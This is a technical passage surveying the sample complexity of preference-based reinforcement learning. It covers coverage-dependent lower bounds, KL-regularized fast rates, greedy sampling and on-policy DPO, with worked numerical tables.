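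The hard problems consist of d/3 prompts, each with its own copy of the four answers. Suppose that for each prompt θ₁ is either +Δ or −Δ, so that either a₁ or a₄ is best by Δ. Only comparisons of a₂ with a₃ reveal which, and they make up a fraction 2/Λ² of the data, or about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt. As in the two-answer problem, this is too few to detect a gap much smaller than Λ√(d/n), so the learner picks the wrong answer for a constant share of the prompts. (The parameter values printed in the proof make a₁ the best answer in every case. Setting θ₁ to ±Δ repairs the argument without changing the theorem.)

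The upper and lower bounds depend on d, n and Λ in the same way. Zhu and colleagues call their algorithm optimal up to constant factors, but one of these factors is 1/α², which grows exponentially with the reward range. If the largest reward gap is 5, this factor is about 22,600. The lower bound has no such factor, so the two theorems do not show whether a large reward range makes the problem this much harder.

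Pessimism is also hard to carry out. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network, and they point to penalties that keep the policy close to the original one as a substitute. A KL penalty also changes the rate, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has offline guarantees of order 1/ε. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the guarantee for a greedy policy requires data that cover every policy that would be greedy under some candidate reward function, whereas pessimism needs coverage of the best policy alone. But to set the size of the penalty, the learner must know the reference policy and have an upper bound in advance on how badly the best candidate misfits the true reward. A worst-case bound is always available, but it may be too loose to be useful.

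No method that learns from fixed data can avoid the dependence on coverage. Earlier lower bounds established a minimum number of pairs by using the fact that a small dataset may not contain the best answer. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, on how fast the error can fall as n grows. This bound applies to every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the base policy, including direct preference optimization.

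### When people compare whole trajectories

Coverage has two meanings in tasks with several steps. State-action coverage is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, between how often the pair occurs under the target policy and how often it occurs in the data. Trajectory coverage is the largest such ratio over complete trajectories. It is never smaller than state-action coverage, because the probability of a state-action pair at a given step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it then.

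Trajectory coverage can be exponentially larger than state-action coverage because the per-step ratios multiply. Suppose the target policy always takes a certain action and the data-collecting policy takes it with probability 1/C at each of H steps. State-action coverage is then C, but trajectory coverage is C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, each of the target policy's actions appears in half of the recorded trajectories, but all twenty appear together in about one in a million.

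Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can succeed with only state-action coverage because the data include a reward at every step. An algorithm can learn the value of the first action from some trajectories and the value of the second from others, then add them to evaluate a sequence that isn't in the data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, ask whether this still works when people compare only complete trajectories and the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory.

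Their answer is no. The proof uses two problems, each with one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. At each step the data-collecting policy takes a₁ with probability 1/C, where C is at least 2. Every trajectory has reward ½ except the one that consists entirely of a₁, which has reward ½ + x in the first problem and ½ − x in the second. The best policy in the first problem always takes a₁, while in the second any policy that never produces the all-a₁ trajectory is best. No policy can do well in both, since its shortfalls from the best expected reward in each problem add up to at least x.

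A comparison helps tell the problems apart only if exactly one of its two trajectories is the special one. In all other pairs the rewards are equal, and the label is a coin toss in both problems. About 2/C^H of the pairs are informative. Detecting a gap of x takes about 1/x² informative pairs, or about C^H/x² pairs in total. With n pairs, any algorithm therefore has a shortfall of at least order √(C^H/n) on one of the problems, with this bound capped at a constant.

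With x = 0.2, an informative pair is the same as a comparison in the two-answer problem, where the lower bound for a 5% error rate was about 81 comparisons. Dividing this bound by the share of informative pairs gives the following figures for C = 2.

| Steps H | State-action coverage | Trajectory coverage | Comparisons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | about 160 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | about 42,000 |
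| 20 | 2 | 1.05 million | about 43 million |
| 30 | 2 | 1.07 billion | about 44 billion |

Even when the state-action coverage C is between 1 and 2, the number of comparisons needed grows like 2^H in the worst case. Zhan and colleagues show this using two starting states. Episodes begin in one of them with probability C − 1, and only those episodes can follow the special trajectory. The data-collecting policy acts at random in those episodes.

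They also give an algorithm, FREEHAND, which applies pessimism to a general class of reward functions. They call its last step "distributionally robust", but the worst case is taken over reward functions that fit the data, not over environments. The number of comparisons FREEHAND needs is at most proportional to trajectory coverage, and often far smaller if the class of rewards is simple. A separate lower bound shows that this dependence is necessary for general rewards. If FREEHAND uses one of the data-collecting policies as its reference, the policy it learns is also, with high probability, at least as good as that one.

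These lower bounds are sometimes hard to attribute to the use of comparisons. In the table's third row, a learner that could see each trajectory's exact reward would still need about a million trajectories before the special one was likely to turn up. Comparisons raise the requirement from one million to 43 million, but the exponential growth comes from combining fixed data with a reward that can't be split into steps. Zhan and colleagues write that assumptions about the reward's structure might relax the requirement.

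### Rewards that add up over steps

Later work has confirmed this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards and that the learner sees only the total. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and passes them to an ordinary offline algorithm. For any policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most of order

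H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log|ℛ| / n ),

where C_sa is the state-action coverage of π and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. Trajectory coverage doesn't appear. With two actions at each of 20 steps and a single state, there are a million possible trajectories but only 20 unknown differences in reward, and every recorded trajectory bears on all 20 of them.

Jia and colleagues extend this to Bradley–Terry comparisons. They report that the number of samples needed for direct preference optimization depends on state-action coverage, whereas in earlier analyses it depended on trajectory coverage.

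Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how missing step rewards affect the number of trajectories needed. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and one noisy total per trajectory, their pessimistic algorithm needs about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories, and they prove that H⁴/ε² are necessary even when C_sa is at most 2. When step rewards are visible, the known lower bound is H³/ε². Their proof uses a chain of H steps with two actions at each step and deterministic transitions. The noise in a total can be as large as the total's whole range, H, so n totals determine the difference in reward between the two actions at each step only to within about H/√n. Errors of this size at all H steps add up to H²/√n.

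The same algorithm works with comparisons if logistic regression replaces least squares, and its bound depends on H and coverage in the same way "up to preference-model constants". These constants depend on the link function over gaps as large as H, and they can be very large. Zhan and colleagues note that 1/α grows exponentially with the largest total reward, so the bound grows exponentially with H if the total reward grows with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the total reward never exceeds 1. For additive rewards, then, coverage no longer forces an exponential number of comparisons, but the upper bounds still contain an exponential factor when annotators' answers saturate.

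Not every task has an additive reward. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, as with a combination lock or a proof in which one wrong step spoils the rest. They prove that any offline learner then has an expected shortfall of at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

on some problem, even with state-action coverage of at most 2. Getting below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. This learner sees whether each trajectory succeeded. One that sees only comparisons can't do better with the same trajectories, since anyone who knows the outcomes can simulate the comparisons.

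Which case is closer to language models depends on what annotators judge. Zhan and colleagues defend their general rewards by pointing out that the RL4LM benchmarks for language models all use metrics defined over entire trajectories. The quality of the base policy matters at least as much. If it takes the right step 95% of the time instead of half the time, trajectory coverage is about 2.8 for 20 steps and about 169 for 100 steps. A factor of C^H in a worst-case theorem is therefore much less of a concern when the base policy is already good at the task than when it is nearly random.

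### Problems with a clear best answer

All the lower bounds so far describe the worst problem in a class. The error can fall much faster when the best action is clearly better than the rest. For comparisons of single actions, Zhan and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε² if every other action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed margin. Their algorithm for this case is greedy. It doesn't need pessimism because, unlike in the four-answer example, one of the two actions in each comparison comes from a distribution that covers all the actions.

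Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, go further. They use the same linear, one-step setting as Zhu and colleagues and assume that each prompt has a unique best answer. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, has an expected shortfall of

exp(−Ω(n/Γ)),

where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent and Γ measures the difficulty of the particular problem. (Chen and Tan write H for this parameter, which here stands for the horizon.) To halve the exponent's distance from any target, the learner needs only proportionally more comparisons: going from a shortfall of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ roughly doubles n, whereas under a 1/ε² rate it multiplies n by 10,000.

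Like P2R, RL-LOW first converts each compared pair's share of wins into a reward gap. To estimate the gap between any two answers, it combines these measurements with weights w, chosen so that the weighted feature differences add up to the difference between the two answers. Many choices of weights may do this, and RL-LOW takes the one that minimises

V = Σ w² / N,

where N is the share of the dataset devoted to each compared pair. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to V/n. If the true gap is Δ, the estimate has the wrong sign with probability of about exp(−c · nΔ²/V) for some constant c. The difficulty of ruling out a rival answer is therefore about V/Δ², and Γ is governed by the hardest rival. It is large when the best answer has a close competitor or when few comparisons bear on the difference between them.

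Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of exp(−O(n/Γ)) for any algorithm, which matches the upper bound up to the constant in the exponent. The proof has to compare each problem with neighbouring ones that have different best answers because, as with a minimax bound, a single problem is not enough to establish it. If no choice of weights works, because the data contain no information about some difference between two answers, no algorithm can bring the shortfall to zero on every problem consistent with the data.

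An exponential rate is compatible with the minimax rate of 1/√n because Chen and Tan hold the problem fixed as n grows, while a minimax bound allows a new worst problem for every n. With two answers, a gap of Δ between them and a majority vote over n comparisons, the expected shortfall is at most about Δ · exp(−nΔ²/8). This bound falls exponentially in n if Δ is fixed, but for a given n it is largest at Δ = 2/√n, where it equals about 1.2/√n.

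| Comparisons n | Shortfall if the gap is 0.2 | Worst gap for this n | Shortfall at the worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.027 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 1,600 | 0.00007 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 6,400 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Larger gaps are easy to detect, and the learner's mistakes on smaller ones do little harm. RL-LOW also has a worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n. A language model's many prompts will probably include some whose two best answers are almost tied. These near-ties make Γ very large, even though choosing the wrong answer there hardly matters, so the exponential rate may appear only after far more comparisons than anyone collects.

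A clear best answer doesn't make up for missing data either. In the four-answer example, a₄ beats a₁ by 1, a large gap. But the only comparison that bears on this gap is 1/n of the dataset, so V equals n, n/Γ stays constant, and the exponential guarantee gives no useful bound at any sample size. The pessimistic policy still succeeds there because the data cover the best answer, but its guarantee is limited to such problems. If θ₁ were +1 instead of −1, a₁ would be the best answer by 1, and the pessimistic policy would still avoid it.

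## The case that a KL penalty lowers the cost

The lower bounds in the last two sections are for maximising expected reward alone, and most of them grow like 1/ε². Developers of language models usually maximise the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the base policy. Under this objective, a policy is ε-optimal if its penalised value is within ε of the best penalised value. The number of comparisons needed can then grow like 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the number instead of quadrupling it.

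### Why reward errors count squared

Papers on this subject mostly write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. The best penalised policy, π*, is the base policy reweighted by exp(ηr). Read backwards, this means that r equals (1/η) · log(π*/π_base) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this expression into the objective shows that any policy π falls short of the best penalised value by exactly

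(1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows like the square of the difference between them. Since π* changes smoothly with the reward, a small error in the reward causes a small change in the policy, and the loss is proportional to the square of that change.

Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A earns Δ more. The best penalised policy gives A with probability σ(ηΔ), where σ is the logistic function. A learner that misjudges the gap by e gives A with probability σ(η(Δ + e)), and its shortfall is at most

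η e² / 8.

With Δ = 0.2 and η = 10, the best policy gives A 88% of the time. A learner that estimates the gap at 0.1 gives A 73% of the time and loses 0.0083. A learner with half that error, which estimates the gap at 0.15, gives A 82% of the time and loses 0.0017, about a fifth as much.

Without a penalty, the learner's policy switches from always A to always B when the estimated gap changes sign. An error of size e does no harm if the true gap is larger than e, but if the gap is slightly smaller than e, the error can make the learner pick the worse option and lose the whole gap. The worst-case loss is therefore about e, not a multiple of e².

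From n comparisons, a learner can estimate a small gap to within about 2/√n, so the expected penalised loss is at most about η/(2n). For majority vote without a penalty, the expected loss at the worst gap is about 0.34/√n, using a normal approximation. For a loss of 0.001, the penalised learner needs about 5,000 comparisons when η = 10, and the unpenalised one needs about 116,000.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for any number of answers. The shortfall is at most η times the squared reward error, averaged over the answers of a policy between the learned one and the best one. Earlier analyses of the penalised objective bounded the shortfall by the reward error itself, and so arrived at 1/ε² despite the penalty.

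### The lower bound for comparisons

Zhao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

min( η · log N / ε, log N / ε² )

comparisons on some problem. Here N is the covering number of the reward class, the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them on all prompts and answers. It counts how many noticeably different rewards the learner has to choose between. For rewards that are linear in d features, log N is roughly proportional to d.

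The theorem requires ε < 1/256 and η > 4. With η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 10,000 · log N and the second is 1,000,000 · log N, a hundred times larger. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/η, which is the penalty weight β, so the penalty reduces the number of comparisons only if the developer wants an accuracy finer than β. For η = 10, this holds for every ε the theorem allows, but for η = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the terms are equal and the penalty gives no reduction.

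The hard problems have M prompts with two answers each, and on every prompt one answer earns c more than the other. The base policy gives both answers equally often, so poor coverage plays no part. A policy that favours the wrong answer to a prompt loses at least

(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2)

on that prompt. If ηc is large, this is close to c/2, the same as without a penalty. If ηc is small, it is only about ηc²/8. For mistakes to cost 0.001 when η = 10, the gap c must then be about 0.028, whereas without a penalty a gap of 0.002 is enough. The larger gap is fourteen times as wide, so a learner can detect it with about 200 times fewer comparisons. In other words, the penalty makes it cheap to confuse two nearly equal answers, and only confusions that are easier to avoid still matter.

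Each prompt needs its own comparisons, so the total grows with M. (The published proof sets N equal to M, but the class contains 2^M reward functions, so log N is about 0.69M, which gives the theorem as stated.) The two conditions on ε and η keep the gap c below 1/4. The bound therefore comes from problems with small reward gaps, where each comparison is about as informative as possible.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for annotators who give numerical ratings. By this measure, the penalty helps equally with either kind of feedback.

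### Two batches of comparisons

Their algorithm for reaching the fast rate collects comparisons twice. In the first batch, annotators compare m pairs of answers from the base policy. The algorithm fits a reward model and forms the best penalised policy for it. In the second batch, annotators compare n pairs sampled from this intermediate policy. The algorithm then fits the reward again on all the data and returns the corresponding policy. Up to constants, the batches need

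m ≈ η² D² · e^R · log(N/δ) and n ≈ (η/ε) · e^R · log(N/δ)

comparisons, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and R the reward range. The coverage coefficient D² compares how much two candidate rewards can differ on any single answer with how much they differ on average over the base policy's answers.

The first batch only needs to be large enough to estimate every reward to within about 1/η. The intermediate policy's probabilities are then within a constant factor of the best policy's, so the second batch covers the answers the best policy is likely to give. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. With η = 10, ε = 0.001 and D² = 100, each batch needs 10,000 comparisons times the common factor e^R · log(N/δ). If coverage multiplied the second term, that term would be a million times the same factor. In a simulation with five possible answers,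 splitting the comparisons equally between the two batches gave a much smaller shortfall than taking them all from the base policy.

The upper bound has a factor of e^R that the lower bound lacks, so the two match only when the reward range R is bounded by a constant. For a range of 5, the factor is about 148. With numerical ratings, the factor is R² instead, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the exponential to the nonlinear link function.

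The second batch also requires fresh answers and labels, which a developer with a fixed dataset can't obtain. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for learners that observe rewards in a fixed dataset, under both strong and weak penalties. The earlier work it improves on had already shown that, under a strong penalty, the learner needs at least on the order of ηC · log N/ε samples, where C is the coverage ratio between the best penalised policy and the data. So even at the fast rate, the number of samples needed from fixed data still scales with C. However, the penalty limits C, which can't exceed e^η if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data come from the base policy.

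### Greedy sampling

This ceiling also explains why a simpler method can work. Online learning algorithms usually rely on optimism, which means adding a bonus to the estimated reward of answers with little data so that the learner tries them. Optimism, like the pessimism used in offline learning, requires calculating how uncertain each estimate is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that neither is needed under the penalised objective. The greedy learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then adopts the policy that would be optimal under the penalised objective if the fitted reward were correct.

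Such a policy is always random. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each answer's probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the base policy. The policy therefore keeps sampling all the answers the base policy can produce, including those whose estimated rewards are too low. The greedy policy in the four-answer example of the previous section lacked this protection because it put all its probability on one answer.

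In the online setting, greedy sampling's regret under the penalised objective grows like log T over T rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable under a strong penalty for learners that observe rewards. If the penalty is weak, with η at least about √(T/K) for K possible actions, regret grows like √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, as it does without a penalty.

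Offline, the greedy guarantee for Bradley–Terry comparisons needs

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C is 1 if the data come from the base policy. The rate is 1/ε, but the constant can be enormous. It is about 120 for η = 1 and about 79 billion for η = 10. Set against a bound of log(N/δ)/ε², the second figure is an improvement only for ε below about 10⁻¹¹. This is an upper bound and may be far too high. In simulations with η = 1 and six actions, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic algorithms, but an experiment with so strong a penalty can't show what happens at η = 10.

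The same paper covers preferences that don't follow from any reward. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no answer is best. The target is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average once the KL penalty is applied to both. Greedy sampling again achieves log T online and 1/ε offline, which previous work on such preferences had not done, but the offline bound includes a factor as large as e^(8η).

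### Other penalties

The fast rate extends beyond the KL divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL divergence with a general f-divergence, which is the average of f(π/π_base) under the base policy for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL penalty.

They analyse two online algorithms that learn from comparisons. One is optimistic and has regret of order log T. The other chooses answers according to how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to errors in the estimated reward, and its shortfall is of order 1/T. Unlike most guarantees in this literature, the second is asymptotic, so it doesn't give the shortfall at a stated number of comparisons.

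Both results require f to have an invertible derivative that is undefined at zero. This excludes total variation, whose derivative takes only two values, and the chi-squared divergence alone, under which the best policy could give some answers zero probability. The sum of the chi-squared divergence and KL satisfies the requirement.

The constant in the bound also depends on f, because f determines how sharply an answer's log-probability can change with its reward. The constant is 1 for KL, less than 1 for the mixture of KL and chi-squared, and at least 1 for forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with ten actions and 25 reward parameters, the mixture also had smaller shortfalls than KL. But each shortfall is relative to the best policy under its own penalty, and these best policies differ, so a smaller shortfall doesn't imply a policy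 that annotators would judge better.

### Tasks with many steps

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same two regimes in discounted Markov decision processes. A simulator provides N samples of the next state for each state-action pair (N is no longer the covering number here), and H is the effective horizon. Up to constants and logarithms, the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall is

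min( √(H³/N), H³/(βN) ).

The upper bound holds once N is at least of order H. The matching lower bound also applies to algorithms that choose where to sample, as long as ε is not too large. The best previous guarantee at the fast rate grew with H⁵. The regimes meet at ε ≈ β, as in the one-step case. For H = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 10 billion samples per pair, compared with a trillion without a penalty.

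This learner knows the rewards and must learn only the transitions, so the theorem bounds the number of interactions with the environment, not the number of human comparisons. The lower bound still applies to RLHF, as the one for episodic tasks did, because the hard problems used to prove it all share the same rewards. Nobody has yet proved matching upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed in multi-step tasks with a KL penalty.

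### Whether the penalised optimum is the right target

One can object that all these results concern a different goal, and that the best penalised policy may be far from the policy people want. In the two-answer example with Δ = 0.2 and η = 10, the best penalised policy still gives the worse answer 12% of the time. This lowers the average reward by 0.024, which is 24 times the learner's target accuracy of 0.001, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the loss. The gap can be much wider when the base policy rarely gives the best answer. Suppose one answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and the base policy gives the good answer once in a thousand samples. With η = 5, the best penalised policy gives it only 13% of the time.

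With a weaker penalty, the best penalised policy earns closer to the maximum reward, but the fast rate disappears. For two equally likely answers, this policy loses at most about 0.28/η in reward, so keeping the loss to 0.001 requires η of about 280. The estimate η/(2ε) then gives about 140,000 comparisons, no fewer than without a penalty. Liu makes the same point for tasks with many steps and a uniform base policy over A actions. The penalised and unpenalised optima differ by at most βH · log A, so a developer who uses the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum must set β to about ε/(H · log A). This is below ε, and the number of samples is again of order H³/ε² per pair.

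Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that the debate mixes up two criteria. Penalised regret measures how well the learner has recovered an entire randomised policy, including the probabilities of answers other than the best one. Many applications use the learned reward only to select one answer from several. For these, Kang proposes temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the answer with the highest estimated reward. This changes the standard of success but not the data or the fitting method.

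Under Kang's assumptions, expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough for a regret of ε. Online, total regret stays bounded no matter how long learning continues. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a compact class and that, under every reward in that class, the best answer to each prompt scores higher than all others by a fixed margin. A candidate reward therefore either ranks the best answers first and has no regret, or has at least some minimum regret. Candidates with regret fit the comparisons measurably worse, and the chance that one of them still fits best shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

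So optimising the penalised objective can be harder or easier than finding the best answer, as the two-answer problem shows. The figures below are the approximate numbers of comparisons needed for an expected shortfall of ε, with η = 10 for the penalised policy.

| ε | Top answer, gap 0.2 | Penalised policy, gap 0.2 | Penalised policy, worst gap | Top answer, worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 660 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 116,000 |
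| 0.0001 | 1,080 | 21,000 | 50,000 | 11.6 million |
| 0.00001 | 1,510 | 212,000 | 500,000 | 1.16 billion |

When one answer is clearly better than the other, the learner soon identifies it but takes much longer to learn that it should give that answer 88.1% of the time instead of, say, 87%. When the two answers are nearly tied, the better one is hard to identify, but the right probabilities are easy to approximate because they are close to one half.

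Kang's analysis therefore partly answers the objection. A developer who wants the best answer can train with the penalty and then use the reward model to select the top answer, which avoids the 12% of worse answers that the penalised policy produces. If the margin assumption holds, this takes few comparisons. Kang defends the assumption by noting that people can hardly perceive very small differences between answers. But the assumption requires one best answer that beats every alternative, and a language model can nearly always produce a second answer that differs from the best one only by a comma. The theorem also proves that the exponential rate is positive but not how large it is, so it doesn't give a number of comparisons. The rate could be very low for an answer that the base policy rarely produces.

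Kang's simulations support the general pattern under favourable conditions. An exponential curve fitted the offline results better than a 1/n curve, with R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. Kang searched randomly generated problems for one with a clear best answer, and in the chosen problem the best answer led by at least 0.27 in all 20,000 contexts. As Kang acknowledges, the experiment did not meet the theorem's margin condition, because the rewards the learner could fit included one that ties all the actions.

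A different reply is that developers want the penalised policy itself, because the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. On this view, the 12% is what they give up for safety. Whether a KL penalty gives enough protection when the reward model is wrong is a separate question. A developer who accepts this reply can use the 1/ε rate as it stands. One who wants the highest expected reward still faces the 1/ε² lower bound whenever near-ties are possible, because the penalty changes the goal but doesn't change how much information a comparison provides.

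## Whether the learner can choose what is compared

In the worst case that Zhan and colleagues built for fixed data, almost every comparison is uninformative. With 20 steps, two actions and a gap of 0.2, the learner needs at least 43 million comparisons. If it could choose its own trajectories, it would take the same action 20 times and ask people to compare the result with any other trajectory. It would then need about 270 answers, as in the two-answer problem.

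Choice helps this much because both problems in the proof have the same special trajectory, so the learner knows which trajectory to ask about. If any of the million trajectories could be the special one, the learner would have to search for it. Each comparison shows people two trajectories, so 262,000 comparisons would cover at most half of them. Choosing well removes uninformative comparisons, but it doesn't make any single answer less noisy. The saving also depends on whether the learner may choose prompts, outputs, pairs to label, or only the policies that generate the outputs.

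### Finding the best answer at all

With a language model, the learner usually can't ask for feedback on an answer until some policy has produced it. If the base policy gives the best answer with probability p, then n samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and it takes 1/p samples on average to see it. For p = 0.001, the average is 1,000 samples, and reaching a 95% chance of seeing the answer takes 2,995.

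A KL penalty limits how much a very rare answer matters, because it caps the best penalised policy's coverage ratio at e^(R/β). For a reward range of R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. Suppose one answer has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. If the base policy gives the good answer once in 1,000 samples, the best penalised policy gives it 96% of the time, and the coverage ratio is about 957. If the base policy gives it once in a million samples, the ratio is about 21,600, near the cap, but the best penalised policy still gives the good answer only 2% of the time. Missing an even rarer answer barely lowers the penalised objective.

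Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound of this kind even for a learner that can choose any prompt and sample from the base policy or from any policy that reweights it according to a linear reward. Each sample comes with its d features. The learner has a list of all possible answers but can see an answer's features only by sampling it.

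In the hard problem, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can search through the reweighted policies for one that favours this answer, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can keep sampling from the base policy until the answer turns up. For R = 1 and d of at least 1/β³, it must draw on the order of

min( C, e^(1/(2β)) )

samples, where C is the largest coverage ratio in the class of problems. The only alternative is to ask for feedback at least one eighth as many times as there are possible answers, which amounts to working through the list. With β = 0.1 the exponential term is about 148, far below the ceiling of 22,000. Foster and colleagues state the bound with the full exponent, R/β, in their introduction, but their theorem proves only half of it.

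This theorem bounds the number of samples from the model, which are easier to obtain than human judgements. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites it as proof that any learner, online or offline, needs about C samples, and readers could easily mistake this for a bound on labels. Foster and colleagues themselves write that coverage is "not necessary for data efficiency".

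Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows why. It draws many pairs of answers from the base policy and at first asks for feedback only when the difference between two answers' features points in a direction that earlier questions have covered poorly. With d features, this can happen only a limited number of times, however many pairs it draws. It then collects further feedback on answers that its current reward estimate favours. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs

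d²R² / (β · min(ε, β))

labels, regardless of coverage. These labels are numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues write that the method extends readily to comparisons, since it asks about two answers at a time.

The amount of computation still depends on coverage. The number of samples SpannerSampling draws is about C · R²/β² times the square of the number of labels. With d = 10, R = 1, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C = 22,000, the formulas give 100,000 labels and about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples. The number of samples is polynomial in every quantity, as the theorem guarantees, but no one could generate that many.

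A learner that labels whatever its current policy produces doesn't get this saving in labels. Foster and colleagues quote a result by Xie and colleagues (2024) that online direct preference optimization (DPO) needs at least on the order of min(C, e^(R/β)) labels on some problems, even with few features. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus and needs only about d²/ε² labels, although such bonuses can fail when reward gaps are large. Nobody knows how to optimise XPO's objective efficiently.

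### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers who train on-policy usually don't select which prompts or response pairs to compare, but they regularly replace the policy that generates the pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares this practice with learning only from pairs generated by the base policy, in the one-step setting with Bradley–Terry annotators and linear rewards.

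Its lower bound uses a single prompt with d answers. The target policy, the best penalised policy, gives each answer with similar probability, while the base policy nearly always gives the same one. Most pairs from the base policy therefore contain the same answer twice, and their labels provide no information. For any method that learns from n pairs from the base policy, the worst-case KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order C/n, up to a cap of about 1/d², where C compares how much the features vary under the target and base policies. Here C is about e^(R/β), where R is the reward gap between the common answer and the others.

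The divergence grows as the square of the error in the policy's parameters, so reducing the parameter error to ε takes about C/ε² comparisons. This is consistent with the 1/ε rate in the previous section, because the penalised shortfall is also roughly the square of the parameter error.

On-policy DPO works in rounds. It samples pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, fits a new policy and starts again. A first batch of about C comparisons is enough for a rough estimate. The resulting policy gives the rare answers more often, so the second batch is more informative than the first, and the policy fitted to it generates better data still. In each round the error shrinks by a constant factor until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The total number of comparisons is at most of order

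max( (R/β)²/ε², C · log(R/(βε)) ).

The factor for poor coverage multiplies 1/ε² when the data come from the base policy, but here it multiplies only a logarithm. The two-batch algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has a similar advantage. If we ignore constants and the dependence on d, the formulas give the following numbers for R/β = 10 and C = 22,000.

| Parameter error ε | Base policy only, at least | Updated policies, at most |
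|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 100 million |

Taken literally, the omitted factors cancel the whole saving in the table. The upper bound contains a numerical factor of about 2,800 even when rewards are of order 1, and its dependence on d is worse than the lower bound's by a further factor of about d. At R/β = 20, however, C is about 485 million, so a saving remains for problems with a few dozen features. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage for on-policy data when coverage is extremely poor, but leaves open how large the advantage is in milder cases.

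If coverage worsens fast enough with distance from the target, the batches can differ in size. The first must be large because coverage is poor, and the last because the final estimate must be precise, but those in between can be much smaller. The number of rounds then no longer depends on ε.

The paper also reports experiments in which reward models, not people, supplied the labels. The larger one used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base policy and prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The base policy scored 32.0.

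| Method | Fixed data | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

Preference distillation trains on the probabilities that the reward model assigns to each preference, and REBEL trains on differences in its scores. REBEL fell back to 42.9 by the fifth round. The paper had predicted this decline because REBEL ties each new policy to the previous one instead of the base policy, so the reward's effect accumulates with every round. A version that corrects for this reached 44.1 in the fifth round and was still improving.

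These results favour on-policy data, but they don't measure how many labels it saves. On-policy training received new labels in each round, while the fixed-data runs made three passes over their data (five for REBEL). On-policy DPO was slightly behind the fixed-data run after the first round, which also used answers from the base policy, and led by about four points after two more batches of labels. A smaller experiment on summarisation, averaged over five runs, has the same limitation. On-policy DPO made large gains while fixed-data DPO stopped improving early and then got worse, but the fixed-data run used only the labels from the first of five rounds. Extra labels are easy to get from a reward model, but with human annotators a fair test would hold the number of labels constant.

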